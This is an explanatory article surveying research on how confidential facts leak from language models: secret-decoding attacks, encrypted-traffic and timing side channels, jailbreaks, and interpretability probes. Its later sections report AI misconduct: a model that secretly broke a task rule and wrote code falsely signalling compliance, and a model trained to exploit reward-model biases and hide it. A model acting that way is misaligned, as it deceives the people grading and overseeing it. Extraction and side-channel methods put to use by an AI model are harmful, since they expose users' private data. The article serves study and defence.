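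Some earlier studies had reported AUCs of about 0.8 for large models. They used texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. Newer texts mention newer events, so an attacker could separate the two groups by date without querying the model. Hayes and colleagues note that existing attacks often barely beat guessing when researchers draw both groups from the same source.

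An outsider would probably struggle to detect a confidential document that a model saw once among billions of others. A fact that a company trains into a model through many repetitions is much easier to detect. In the experiments, larger models were more vulnerable when the amount of training data was held fixed. Today's largest models are far bigger than those tested, and it is unclear how the results carry over to them.

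### When the observer sees no scores

Companies can't prevent membership inference just by withholding token probabilities. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), Choquette-Choo and colleagues attacked classifiers that returned only a label. The attacker makes many slightly altered versions of an input and counts how often the label stays the same, since a model's decisions tend to be more stable around its training examples. The refusals that Serpa and colleagues counted are the same kind of evidence, because an observer only needs to see whether the model repeats the list.

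When a language model picks tokens at random, an observer can gradually estimate their probabilities by repeating the same query. If a word has a 10% chance of coming next, it will appear in about 250 of 2,500 replies, with a standard deviation of 15, so the observer can estimate its probability to within about 0.6 percentage points. This takes many more queries than reading the probability directly, as Kaneko and Baldwin also found with their attacks.

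An observer who can see a model's reasoning trace can also count words in it. One of the simple attacks in *When Reasoning Leaks Membership* (2026) counts phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait", on the hypothesis that these signs of hesitation are more common when the text wasn't in the model's training data.

### Is a particular prompt or secret in use?

*Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin et al., 2025) applies the idea to prompts. A developer who suspects that a competitor has copied its system prompt can run the prompt on the same public model, collect replies to ordinary questions, and compare them with the competitor's replies to the same questions.

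A permutation test checks whether two such sets of replies differ by more than chance would explain. The developer measures the difference between the sets, then repeatedly shuffles all the replies into two new sets and measures the difference each time. If only 10 of 1,000 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the original, chance is unlikely to explain it, so the two services probably use different prompts or settings. A small difference is weaker evidence that the prompts are the same, since different prompts can produce similar replies to these questions.

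Fairoze and colleagues used the same approach to recover a secret number from a prompt. They gave a public model many numbers they had chosen, collected its replies to harmless requests (mostly for random numbers), and trained a small language model, the *decoder*, to predict each number from the replies. They then ran the decoder on replies from a model given an unknown number, without using token probabilities.

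The decoder recovered every two-digit secret held by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered 82% of Opus's secrets and 44% of Gemini's. For Opus, the attacker made one request per digit, each based on the digits recovered so far. By the bits-per-query bound, recovering 82% of Opus's four-digit secrets from four replies each requires an average of at least 2.5 bits per reply. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked nothing detectable at four digits or more. These figures describe a well-prepared attacker, because the researchers picked the best combination of request and decoder for each model.

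The leak has been attributed to the model avoiding the number it must protect, but this can't fully explain it. A random four-digit number should appear in only about one of every 100 replies that list 100 numbers each, so its absence from a single reply is almost no evidence that it is the secret. Yet the decoder must have got the first digit of Opus's secret number right at least 82% of the time from one such reply. The secret presumably affects the model's choice of many other numbers too, perhaps because the model avoids those that begin the same way.

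More emphatic instructions made some secrets easier to decode. The table shows how often the decoder correctly identified a digit of a two-digit secret. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Model | Long formal secrecy policy | Standard instruction | One short sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% |

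The researchers trained the decoder only on replies written under the standard instruction, so a decoder trained on replies written under the short sentence might have done better in the last column. But this difference in training doesn't explain the higher scores under the formal policy, since the decoder wasn't trained on replies written under that policy either. Each figure is based on only ten secret numbers, however.

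Other material in the prompt can hide the signal. When the two-digit secret was one line in a memory file that contained many other numbers, the decoder recovered it 3% of the time from Opus and 1% from GPT-5.4, down from 38% and 49% in a simpler prompt. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate stayed at about 60%. The decoder never did noticeably better than chance on the unprotected numbers in the same prompts.

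Fairoze and colleagues also tested whether an email written by Opus reveals which memories about the user were in the prompt. One email explained changes in someone's productivity without mentioning that the user had read two books on adoption, but the trained classifier correctly flagged that memory. Overall, it flagged 64% of the memories that were present and 32% of those that were absent, so a single flag only doubles the odds that a memory was present. At a false-positive rate of 2.4%, it found 14% of the memories, compared with 8% for a language model that looked for explicit mentions. The test covered one user profile.

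Even the length of a reply may carry information. Using 178 real user requests, the researchers found that a decoder given only reply length identified a secret digit 54% of the time for Opus and 41% for GPT-5.4, where chance is 10%. Decoders trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, so the method itself doesn't create the pattern. But this check would not detect differences between collection runs if the researchers gathered the replies for each digit separately.

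Training the four-digit attack on Opus took 200,000 queries and about $5,000, but an attacker only has to do this once. The resulting decoder works against anyone who uses that model, and the victim never sees the training queries.

### What removing a fact leaves behind

Instead of telling a model to keep a fact quiet, a company may try to make it forget the fact through *unlearning*, which is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain texts. Unlearning can reveal which text was targeted. In the loss example, models that never saw the text had a loss of about 2.3. If unlearning raises the target model's loss to 4, that loss fits neither group of reference models, and an attacker can conclude that somebody has worked on this text in particular. To leave no trace, unlearning would have to bring the loss to what it would have been if the model had never seen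 the text, which is hard to know without retraining the model without that text.

An attacker who has the versions of a model from before and after unlearning can compare their outputs. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2021) showed for ordinary classifiers that the change in output after a deletion can reveal the deleted record, in many cases more reliably than the original model's output alone. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) reports that a classifier can detect from a language model's text whether the model has undergone unlearning. This may help an observer decide where to look for the erased fact, but it doesn't recover the fact itself.

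### Harmless answers that add up

A company's assistant might refuse to discuss cash but say that hiring is frozen, that the company now pays suppliers after 90 days, and that it has postponed an office move. If each of these is three times as likely when the company is short of cash as when it isn't, and they are otherwise unrelated, together they multiply the odds of a shortage by 27. An observer who had thought a shortage 10% likely would now think it 75% likely.

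Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, automated this kind of inference for dangerous knowledge. A small open model, the adversary, received a multiple-choice question about hazardous biology or chemistry. It broke the question into innocent-looking parts, put these to a larger model protected by a safety filter, and used the replies to answer the original question. Let $p$ be the probability that the adversary gave to the correct answer before the exchange and $p'$ the probability afterwards. The researchers measured the leak as

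$$p'\log\frac{p'}{p}.$$

The factor $p'$ makes a rise from 10% to 90% count a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold.

On the biology questions, the average leak was 0.95 with a Mistral model as the adversary and 0.59 with a Llama model. A jailbreak that tried to get the forbidden answer outright scored 0.43 and 0.28, and set off the safety filter more often. The chemistry results showed the same pattern, but with Mistral the difference could easily be chance. The measure also counts as leakage from the larger model anything the adversary gained just by breaking the question into steps, which the adversary could have done alone.

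Limiting what each reply reveals doesn't necessarily limit what the replies reveal together. Glukhov and colleagues consider $k$ questions fixed in advance, where no single reply reveals more than $\varepsilon$. They show that the expected leak is at most $k\varepsilon$ plus a term for how much the replies depend on one another once the fact is given. This extra term can be larger than $k\varepsilon$. For example, an assistant might give the total pay of a team of ten, and later the total for the nine members other than Ana. A filter that checks each reply separately would approve both because either total alone reveals little about Ana's salary, but subtracting one from the other gives it exactly.

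### What encrypted traffic reveals

All the leaks above are in the text that a model writes. The *serving system*, the hardware and software that runs the model and delivers its replies, creates others. A thought experiment separates the two. Imagine a system that delivers every reply in one piece, after the same delay and padded to the same size. Anything that an outsider can still learn comes from the model's choice of words. Most side channels would disappear, but they usually depend on the model as well:

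| Signal | What the model contributes | What the serving system contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each network packet | The words it chooses | Sends words as they are produced, without padding |
| Total response time | The length of its reasoning and answer | Takes a fairly steady time per token |
| Pace within a reply | How predictable its words are | Processes predictable words faster |
| Delay before the first word | Nothing | Reuses earlier work on the same text |
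| Number of reasoning tokens on the bill | How long it reasons | Reports the number |

Encryption hides the content of a message but usually not its size. Many chat services send each token as soon as the model produces it. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, showed that someone watching the encrypted connection could work out the length of every token by subtracting the size of the fixed part of each packet from the packet's total size.

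Lengths alone leave many possibilities. The sentence "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun missing, has about 800,000 grammatical completions. The researchers therefore trained language models to turn sequences of lengths back into text. The models used each reconstructed sentence as context for the next and learned the assistant's usual phrases from sample chats. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%. The affected services included some from OpenAI and Microsoft.

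Sending several tokens together hides their individual lengths, but the total length remains visible. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that models produce tokens at a steady pace, so the time between packets suggests how many tokens each packet contains.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to identify only the topic of a conversation. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money laundering conversations from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines precision with the share of target conversations found. Scores for Google's and Amazon's models ranged from 71% to 84%.

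The researchers then projected the results to surveillance where only one conversation in about 10,000 is on the target topic. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision while catching a fifth of the target conversations. That precision is much less certain than it sounds because the test appears, from their other projections, to have included only about 2,340 unrelated conversations. A single false alarm among them would have cut the projected precision to 10.5% or less. Even with no false alarms in the test, the true rate could still be about one in 780, which would mean 13 false alarms for every real target conversation. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about these projections. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI changed their systems after the researchers reported the problem, so the figures describe the services before those fixes.

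A larger data set shows that the channel isn't specific to one topic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models. Using only the traffic, a classifier sorted users' requests into six broad kinds, such as summarizing or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy, against 17% by chance. The data set had only ten prompts for each kind, so accuracy on new prompts may be lower. The classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time. Knowing the model is useful because a decoder like the one for secret numbers works best on the model it was trained for.

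### Response time, shared caches and hidden reasoning

An eavesdropper who can't see individual packets clearly may still be able to time the whole reply. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) used response time to estimate how many tokens a model had written. The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so they could infer the target language of a translation from the count with more than 75% precision. In classification tasks, they could also infer the model's decision from the count with more than 70% precision, including for GPT-4o.

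Some ways of speeding up a model create further timing differences. In *speculative decoding*, a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them together, so predictable passages arrive faster. In *prompt caching*, the provider stores its work on a text and reuses it when another request begins the same way. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points out that the delay before the first token then depends on private input. If users share a cache, an attacker can submit a guess at someone else's prompt and see whether the reply starts unusually fast. This is membership inference based on timing, and it works even if the model's words reveal nothing.

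Information can leak before the model runs. *OTRO* (2026) describes how the program that splits a prompt into tokens looks up table entries in memory that depend on the text. Someone able to observe these lookups could learn about the prompt.

Outsiders can also often see how long hidden reasoning is, because providers that withhold the trace usually still charge for it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), which is about checking such bills, shows one that lists 2,624 reasoning tokens for a reply of a few hundred. If a model reasons longer when it holds a sensitive fact, anyone who receives the token count could infer that it holds one, but no study seems to have measured how much a forbidden fact changes the count.

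### Inferring refusals from a neighbour's memory

Cloud companies often rent out separate graphics processors (GPUs) in one machine to different customers. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (November 2026), Song, Cao and colleagues showed that this separation can be incomplete. When a model is too big for its GPU, it keeps part of its data in the machine's main memory, which the other customers' GPUs also use. An attacker renting one of those GPUs repeatedly times reads of its own memory. These reads take slightly longer while the victim's model is generating text, so the duration of the slowdown indicates the length of the reply.

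If a model's refusals are shorter than its answers, the attacker can also guess whether it refused. A refusal inferred this way reveals the same information about the request as one seen directly. The table gives the balanced accuracy, the average of the share of refusals and the share of answers that the attacker identified correctly (chance is 50%). A run failed if the attacker couldn't tell where one reply ended and the next began.

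| Model | Result of each run |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 65%, 82%, failed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 50%, failed, failed |
| Mistral 7B | no usable difference in any of three runs |

The best result comes from a very small model and 44 prompts. The method also needs pauses of about two seconds between requests and heavy use of the shared memory. The attacker can create that heavy use at some cost.

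Mistral 7B refused only 2 of 22 requests that broke the rules and answered the rest at full length. It didn't leak, because there were almost no refusals for its timing to reveal. In a separate test, Song and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on widely used serving software that writes to main memory in short bursts. There the attacker couldn't tell whether the model was generating text, so the length of its refusals made no difference.

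## Can the fact be read from the model's internal activity?

Users and eavesdroppers can use only what leaves the model. The provider, and anyone with a copy of the weights, can also record the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing each word. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in a brain, because they encode what the model is processing but are hard to decode.

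A forbidden fact can influence the text only through the activations, because the model computes each token's probability from them. But the fact could be present in the middle layers without affecting the model's words, which would leave it completely hidden from users but not from the provider. A fact in the prompt is certain to be in the activations at some point, because the model turns the prompt into activations when it processes it. It is harder to tell whether anyone can still find the fact there while the model writes about something else or refuses to discuss it.

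### Probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders

For each token, a model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, which every layer updates in turn. Let $h_\ell$ be the list after layer $\ell$. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers,

$$\hat y = w\cdot h_\ell + b,$$

with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that researchers fit to examples. They might run a model on reports about 500 companies, half of them short of cash, and choose the weights so that the sum is high for those companies and low for the others. If the sum also separates companies that played no part in the fitting, the activations carry information about cash.

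The *logit lens* needs no fitting. Normally only the last layer's list goes through the step that produces token probabilities. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer, as if it were the last:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(U^{\top} h_\ell).$$

Here $U$ is the model's own matrix for scoring tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If "cash" is a likely next token in the middle of the model but not at the end, later layers have lowered its probability.

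A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few *features* chosen from thousands. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. If a feature for debt is active while the assistant writes about office plants, the model may also be processing something about debt.

### A word the model may only hint at

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tried the last two methods on models that play Taboo, a game of describing a word without saying it. They trained 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each with its own secret word. The training conversations contained hints and wrong guesses but never the word itself, so each model had to infer it.

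While the "smile" model wrote hints, the logit lens gave "smile" a high probability around layers 30 to 37 of 42. The peaks often fell on unremarkable tokens such as "a" and "the". The researchers therefore averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole reply, dropped the tokens the model had written, and guessed the remaining token with the highest average. A sparse autoencoder at the same layer had a feature for "smile" that was strongly active at several points in the reply.

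The logit lens identified the word from 16.5% of replies and the sparse autoencoder from 12%. Adversarial questions elicited the word 2.4% of the time. But a second language model that only read the hints guessed it 54.5% of the time. The logit lens reaches 75% on a more generous count that allows up to 50 guesses per model. On that count, success means the word is among the top five candidates for any of ten replies.

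### Three planted secrets

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* compares methods that use a model's internal activity with methods that use only its text, on three kinds of secret. The researchers trained each model on examples that required using the secret and others in which the model declined to reveal it.

The taboo models were trained on 300 conversations containing hints about their words and 150 examples of refusing to say the word. The *side constraint* model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, received an ordinary question and a second instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. It learned from about 43,000 examples to answer the question while following the instruction, for instance by explaining the history of smartphones in the style of a telegram. It learned from another 5,000 examples never to reveal or decode the encoded instruction.

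The gender models were trained on 500 questions with answers that assumed the user was a woman or, in a second version, a man. When asked how much iron the user needed, the first model recommended 18 mg a day and the second 8 mg. Both said they could not determine the user's gender when asked for it. On tasks that required the secret, all these models did about as well as models without this training whose prompts stated it, so they had learned to use the secret even though they denied knowing it.

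In the test, a small auditor model saw a single exchange and was told what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction (the side constraint). GPT-4 scored the closest of the five from 0 to 100. "Ordinary" prompts made requests such as asking for a hint, and "direct" prompts pressed the model for its secret. For the internal methods, the auditor also saw tokens or feature descriptions extracted from the activations. The table gives the auditor's success rate in percent, or its average score for the side constraint.

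| What the auditor received | Taboo, ordinary | Constraint, ordinary | Gender, ordinary | Taboo, direct | Constraint, direct | Gender, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 42 | 24 | 52 | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Logit lens tokens | 84 | 19 | 68 | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Tokens most similar to the activations | 85 | 49 | 56 | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Descriptions of autoencoder features | 62 | 20 | 85 | 1 | 26 | 87 |
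| Tokens for autoencoder features | 85 | 35 | 58 | 3 | 42 | 61 |
| A reply that the auditor began | – | – | – | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| A user message that the auditor began | – | – | – | 7 | 97 | 98 |

On ordinary prompts, the best internal method roughly doubled the auditor's success rate for the word and the constraint, and raised it from chance to 85% for gender. The same information taken from the models before their secret training was mostly useless or misleading. It helped slightly, and only with the constraint, because Llama could already decode some Base64.

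The best internal method differed between secrets. Feature descriptions worked well for gender, perhaps because gender is a broad concept, but they and the logit lens both lowered the score for the constraint. An auditor facing an unknown kind of secret would not know which method to trust, so the best figure in each column somewhat overstates how well the auditor would do.

On direct prompts, the text-only methods worked best in all three cases. One of them starts the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and lets the model finish the sentence. The other has the model continue the user's next message, which begins as if the user had guessed the secret. Training had taught the models to keep the secret when writing as the assistant, but apparently not when writing as the user. Adding random noise to the activations or filling the prompt with examples of disclosed secrets helped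 much less. None of these methods worked well on the taboo word, because training had strongly suppressed that one English word. Combining them with a request for the word in another language improved the results.

The researchers explain the weak internal results by noting that a model can refuse without recalling the secret. It needs the word to give a hint, but it only needs to recognize the request to say "I can't reveal the word", so the word may not be in the activations at all. This explains the fall from about 85% to 4% for the taboo models, but the other two secrets showed no such fall. The encoded instruction is in the prompt every time, so the model processes it even when it refuses. A question about the user's gender may itself lead the model to recall what it has learned about gender. A forbidden fact in a system prompt is more like the encoded instruction than the taboo word,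 so a refusal would probably not keep it out of the activations.

Anyone who can decode Base64 can read the secret side constraint in the prompt, so the researchers had to choose an auditor that couldn't decode it.

### Knowledge behind a refusal

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that chat models normally refuse, such as the average IQ of people in a certain occupation. These questions may have no correct answers, so the researchers used jailbreaks to get each model's numerical answer. They then gave the model the harmless prompt "This document describes", followed by the name of the occupation, and recorded its activations at the last token. They tested whether a linear probe could predict the jailbroken answer from these activations.

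For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between the probe's prediction and the answer was around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. A correlation of 0.7 means the probe accounts for about half of the variation in the answers. Results for two smaller models were considerably weaker. All these figures are somewhat too high because they come from whichever layer did best on the test examples.

Chat models start out as *base models*, which predict text and have not yet learned to refuse. Probes fitted to the base models sometimes also worked on the chat versions. In those cases, training the model to refuse seems to have changed the underlying information little.

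A probe that has a weight for each of several thousand numbers can fit any labels for a few hundred examples, even random ones. Testing it on new examples, as Shrivastava and Holtzman did, exposes this memorization. But a probe can pass that test and still compute part of the answer itself. Suppose the model represents how much schooling an occupation requires. A probe fitted to IQ figures obtained by jailbreaking the model could learn to convert schooling into IQ, even if the model had not computed an IQ before anyone asked. Similarly, a probe for diabetes might succeed on every record that mentions insulin even if the model had not inferred the diagnosis. Whether the model or the probe made the inference matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model had worked out, though the patient's diagnosis is exposed either way.

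Even if the model holds the information, it may not be using it. Shrivastava and Holtzman therefore asked the models to compare up to 15,000 pairs, for example by saying which of two countries had more income inequality, and computed an overall ranking from the answers. For two questions about occupations, on IQ and the percentage of women, Gemma 2 9B's ranking correlated above 0.7 with the probe's predictions. They take this as a sign that the model uses the information. But a comparison is much the same question in another form, and the researchers again needed a jailbreak to get an answer. The probe and the comparisons could also both reflect something else, such as an occupation's prestige. Changing the information inside the model and checking whether the output changes with it would give better evidence that the model uses it.

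### Told not to think about aquariums

In an experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's researchers tested whether Claude models can keep a word out of their activations on request. They asked a model to write out a sentence unrelated to aquariums, and either to think about aquariums as it wrote or not to think about them. They had already recorded the model's activations for the request "Tell me about aquariums" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a list of numbers characteristic of aquariums. They then measured how similar the model's activations were to this list as it wrote the sentence.

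Averaged over many words and sentences, the similarity was greater in every model when the instruction was to think about the word. But most models still represented the word more strongly than unrelated words when told *not* to think about it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction. Sentences that only mentioned the word in a positive or negative way, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", made much less difference or none.

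Some of the activity may be there only because the model read the word, so this is not clear evidence of the white bear effect. The researchers compared positive with negative wordings but did not compare the prohibition with a mere mention of the word.

The activity also varied by layer. In the Claude 3 models, it was still above the level for unrelated words in the final layer, where it can affect the next token directly. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, it fell back to that level by the final layer, so these models came closer to hiding a fact from the user while leaving it visible to the provider. But an average similarity near the baseline doesn't establish complete secrecy, because slight changes in the token probabilities could remain. The test also required the model to copy a given sentence. A story leaves far more choices open, and secret words have shown up as themes in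 stories.

### Models that describe activations

A probe can detect only what researchers trained it to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Each question includes a few placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the recorded activations to the oracle's own at those positions. The training set had about a million examples, including questions about hidden system prompts and tasks that involve predicting the text before or after a recorded passage.

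Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the three planted secrets with direct prompts. The oracle named the taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. This comparison is rough because they describe a set of 20 taboo models, while the earlier figure comes from three. On the side constraint, the oracle scored 59 and the earlier method 52, both far below the 97 from having the model continue the user's message.

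An oracle could do well by *text inversion*, which means reconstructing the text the model was reading and answering from that. It would then reveal only what a reader of the conversation could work out. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people and then gave them only a name. The oracles for the open models correctly named the person's favourite food, sport and so on about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was correct 35% of the time. The oracles had never seen the biographies, so they must have got some of the answers from the activations.

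Oracles often give wrong answers without any sign of doubt. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced this problem by asking the same question ten times and keeping the answer only if at least eight replies agreed. In their taboo test, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time without this filter. With it, the oracle answered only 19.4% of the cases but was right in 94.3% of those. In a thousand cases, the filter would cut wrong answers from about 534 to 11, but it would also cut correct answers from about 466 to 183.

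Better training data also made the answers less vague and less often invented. But extra training on particular tasks never made an oracle better than a simple linear probe. Someone who already knows what to look for and has labelled examples may therefore be better off with a probe.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without the question. One copy of a model turns an activation $h$ into a written description $z$, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation $R(z)$. Training makes the average of

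$$\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

as small as possible. A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so this tends to produce informative descriptions, although nothing in the formula requires them to be true or even readable.

In one case, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without using macros. The model used one anyway and added a variable to its code indicating that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and to misleading the grader, but the model wrote nothing of the kind.

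The method can also test whether a model uses what the description mentions. In another experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of an activation from the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activations at that point, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is better evidence of use than a correlation, because editing the content changed the answers. A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

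Details in the descriptions are unreliable. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't contain. General themes were more often right than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often right than those that appeared once. If descriptions mentioned "a confidential health condition" at ten points in a reply, that would therefore be worth taking seriously, but a single mention of epilepsy might be invented.

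The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They checked descriptions of 50 activations per conversation and flagged the conversation if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. However, if just one description in a thousand falsely mentioned an evaluation, checking 50 per conversation would flag about 5% of conversations by mistake. The better evidence is that the share of flagged conversations rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal signal for being tested and fell when they weakened it.

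The last test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Its developers had trained it on an invented research paper listing 52 supposed biases of *reward models*, the programs that score replies during training, and then taught it to exploit most of these biases and conceal this. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. An AI auditor that could question the model and read the descriptions discovered the aim without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

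Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the describing model as a copy of the model under audit, so it had also learned about the invented paper. Some of its success may come from what it had already learned rather than from the other model's activations. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find the secret, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what the activations contained. The taboo results of Karvonen and colleagues don't have this problem, because their oracle started from a model that had never learned the secret words.

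### Secrets that developers trained in

Planted secrets may be unrealistically easy to find. In the first draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, the researchers trained the taboo and gender models only on the secret and how to conceal it. The secret then appeared throughout the models' activations even when it was irrelevant, which made the internal methods look far better than they should have. For the final version, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. Each secret still came from one short round of training, whereas a commercial model goes through many stages and may store what it learns in a more scattered way.

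In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied facts that developers had made models withhold, about political subjects that Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 avoid. These models refuse questions, deflect them or give false answers. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions on such subjects, selected 100 that Qwen3 32B had answered especially inaccurately, and kept 90 of these for the final test. They tested mainly two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both sometimes answered truthfully, so they had at least some of the suppressed knowledge.

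Having the model continue the user's message was the best method for all three planted secrets on direct prompts, but it made these models less truthful than simply asking. The larger one usually finished the user's message and then wrote another censored reply. Starting the assistant's reply still worked, as did putting 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt. Training the smaller model further on general honesty, with no data about the censored subjects, raised the share of known facts it revealed over ten replies from 26% to 73%. Sparse autoencoders had helped to find the planted secrets but found little here. Most of the active features just reflected words already in the text.

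Probes did better, but at an easier task, because they can flag an answer as false but can't supply the missing fact. The researchers fitted them to pairs of examples in which the assistant made the same true statement, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. Although none of the examples concerned China, the probes could tell many of the false answers about censored subjects from the true ones, which suggests that the models represent something about the falsehood as they write it. Asking the model worked at least as well. When the researchers showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, the model judged the answer nearly as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini did. The probe matched this for the smaller model and did worse for the larger one, but took less compute to run.

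These secrets are more natural than planted ones, but they are unusual in other ways. The researchers favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused, which probably made the knowledge easier to bring out. They could also check the answers against an uncensored model, because the facts are public. A company's cash balance couldn't be checked this way, so an auditor who read it from a model's activations would need another way to tell whether the figure was real or invented.

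## Which protections reduce leakage, and what do they cost?

The most thorough protection is to keep the fact out of the model's input. If a model never received a company's cash balance, nobody can read the balance from its activations. Other protections apply later, to the reasoning trace, who can see it, or the reply. They leave the fact in the input, so it can still leak through some channels.

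### Keeping the fact from the model

*Access control* is software outside the model that controls which data the model can reach. When a travel assistant requests a customer's record, for example, the software might return the name and travel dates but not the passport number. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, treats this as the primary protection because it limits exposure before any leak can occur. *AC4A* (2026) describes such a system, designed on the assumption that the agent may be malicious. The user grants permissions, and the agent can't change them.

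Let $F$ be the fact, $X$ everything that the answering model receives, and $V$ everything that the observer sees. If the fact can affect the observer's view only through the model's input, then

$$I(F;V) \le I(F;X).$$

If the input's probability distribution doesn't depend on the fact, the right side is zero, and so is the left. The model's words, refusals, style, reasoning trace, reply length and internal activity then reveal nothing about the fact, so nobody has to examine them one by one. Lee and Lee's program for removing protected names from a document worked this way. But access control can't protect a fact stored in the model's weights, because the model doesn't have to request it.

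Permissions also control which data a model can read, but not what it infers from them. An assistant allowed to read a bank statement, a calendar and an address book can work out that its user is looking for another job. *AC4A* calls access control "necessary but insufficient" because it can confirm that an action is permitted but not that it is the right one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds that agents choose their own steps and that permissions may change while they work. It recommends testing what an agent could have done without authorization as well as what it did. By that standard, an assistant that has seen a password it didn't need is a risk even if it has kept the password secret through a thousand tests.

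Someone also has to decide which data each task needs. Fixed rules are predictable, but writing one for every combination of task and data soon becomes impractical. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) gives this job to a second language model, the *minimizer*, which receives the user's task and profile and passes on only the details that the task requires. The answering model then uses only those details to talk to an outside party, such as a restaurant or doctor's office. The minimizer receives nothing that the outside party writes. If the outside party needs more details, the request goes to the user.

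The researchers tested this design against *context hijacking*, in which the outside party invents circumstances that seem to justify disclosure. In one example, it asks for the user's age and claims that aliens will attack Earth unless the assistant answers. The table compares percentages for AirGapAgent and a single model that holds the whole profile.

| Model | Private data withheld under attack: single model | Private data withheld under attack: AirGapAgent | Needed data shared without attack: single model | Needed data shared without attack: AirGapAgent |
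|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45.2 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 88.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 37.6 | 92.0 | 74.1 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4 | 31.4 | 86.8 | 79.6 | 78.9 |
| Mistral Large | 34.8 | 90.9 | 87.1 | 83.2 |

The design blocked most of the attacks and lowered the models' usefulness by 1 to 10 points. Gemini Ultra also labeled what was appropriate to share, which probably raised its scores.

The minimizer's mistakes account for the remaining leaks in the table. GPT-4 withheld 97.0% of private data when the outside party asked plainly, and 86.8% under attack. The attack can't influence the minimizer, so the difference must come from details the minimizer wrongly passed on, which the answering model withheld until someone gave it a false reason to share them. On a larger set of questions, the minimizer withheld about 90% of private details on average, but only 63% for names and 40% for hours of exercise.

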